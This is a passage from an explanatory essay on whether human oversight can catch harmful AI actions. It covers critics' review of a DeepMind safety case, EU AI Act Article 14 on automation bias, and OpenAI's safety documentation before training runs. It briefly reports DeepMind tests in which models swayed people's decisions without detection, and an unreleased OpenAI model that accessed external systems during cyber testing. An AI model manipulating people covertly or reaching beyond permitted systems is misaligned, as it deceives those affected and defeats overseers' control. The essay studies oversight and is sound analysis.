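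The reviewers support the second objection with two historical cases in which nobody was hiding what they were doing. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

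Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but CrowdStrike's meets it. The CrowdStrike case refutes DeepMind's premise as worded, because "cannot" implies that q is zero. The failure was an accident, and DeepMind could reply that its argument concerns deliberate harm, but checks that let through a faulty update written by mistake would presumably also have let through the same update written on purpose. The example doesn't show how often such a change would get past the checks at Google.

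DeepMind's own tests give a more direct reason for doubt. The reviewers report that in one test, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time. This result is hard to reconcile with a premise that leaves no room for missed failures, although it doesn't measure q for Google's ordinary oversight because the task was artificial.

The review has significant limits. DeepMind clarified the main claim before the project and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little contact with the reviewers. The reviewers couldn't see any internal safety documents DeepMind may have had. They also didn't know whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it as research, yet they judged it by the standard for deployment. DeepMind hadn't defined severe harm, so the reviewers used their own definition. They assessed the case against Assurance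 2.0, a framework that one of them, Bloomfield, helped develop, and some of their objections concern compliance with it.

The counter-case argues fairly convincingly that DeepMind hasn't justified its conclusion, but doesn't claim that severe harm will occur. Neither side measured how often Google's reviewers would catch the model's harmful actions, so the size of the risk is unknown. The safety case's reviewers ask developers who rely on oversight to supply records of how it works, including near misses and evidence that the controls were actually used.

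### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

A developer might try to meet such requests by citing its compliance with the law. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight*, these include risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Approving drafts without reading them might well count as foreseeable misuse.

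The person who oversees the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, remain aware of automation bias, interpret, disregard or override its output, and stop the system. Article 26(2) requires deployers (the organisations that use the system) to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

As of October 2026, nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. Under the amendments of July 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including some in education and criminal justice, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. An AI that drafts medication orders would probably belong to the second group if the EU treats it as a medical device.

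*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) notes that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias but doesn't explicitly require them to reduce it. Laux and Ruschemeier worry that providers will treat this as a duty to put a warning in the manual. A warning may achieve little, since even the trained physicians in the Pakistani trial followed flawed advice. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 should require measures that make the bias less likely, because it calls for effective oversight.

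The law also gives the explicit duty on automation bias to the provider, who controls only some of its causes. A provider can improve the screen and the instructions, but the hospital decides how many orders each pharmacist checks. Laux and Ruschemeier think deployers should share the duty where they control the causes, though Article 26 doesn't mention the bias by name.

A breach would be hard to prove, because a single wrong approval doesn't prove that automation bias caused it, and people may disagree about whether the decision was wrong at all. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system that selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the 80% required by the provider's own fairness test, but the employer may still judge the process fair. In practice, Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine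 the conditions of review, such as how long each decision took.

None of these duties sets a maximum for q, not even the rule that two people must confirm certain biometric matches. A hospital could train its pharmacist, explain automation bias and provide a stop button, and still have a q of 55%. Laux and Ruschemeier suspect that the law gives providers an incentive to make reviewers too suspicious, which would raise s. Compliance records can support the hospital's claims about information, competence and authority, but the hospital still has to measure q.

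### Safety cases before training continues

In August 2026, OpenAI tightened its security controls after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. It also paused its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The following month, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any such run continues. This would partly answer the criticism by Feakins and colleagues, because the safety argument would be made before deployment.

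The senior leaders who can each veto a run are in much the same position as the pharmacist. An unsafe run goes ahead only if every leader fails to stop it. But they all read the same documents, so if the training team and the colleague who writes the dissent both miss a hazard, the leaders may well miss it too.

Several readers may catch more problems if they each write down their doubts before discussing them. The six members of the DeepMind review did this, and their combined list included many of the problems they later developed in detail. How much each person noticed depended on their experience with AI and safety assurance. OpenAI's leaders could likewise record their objections before reading the dissent or hearing what the others think.
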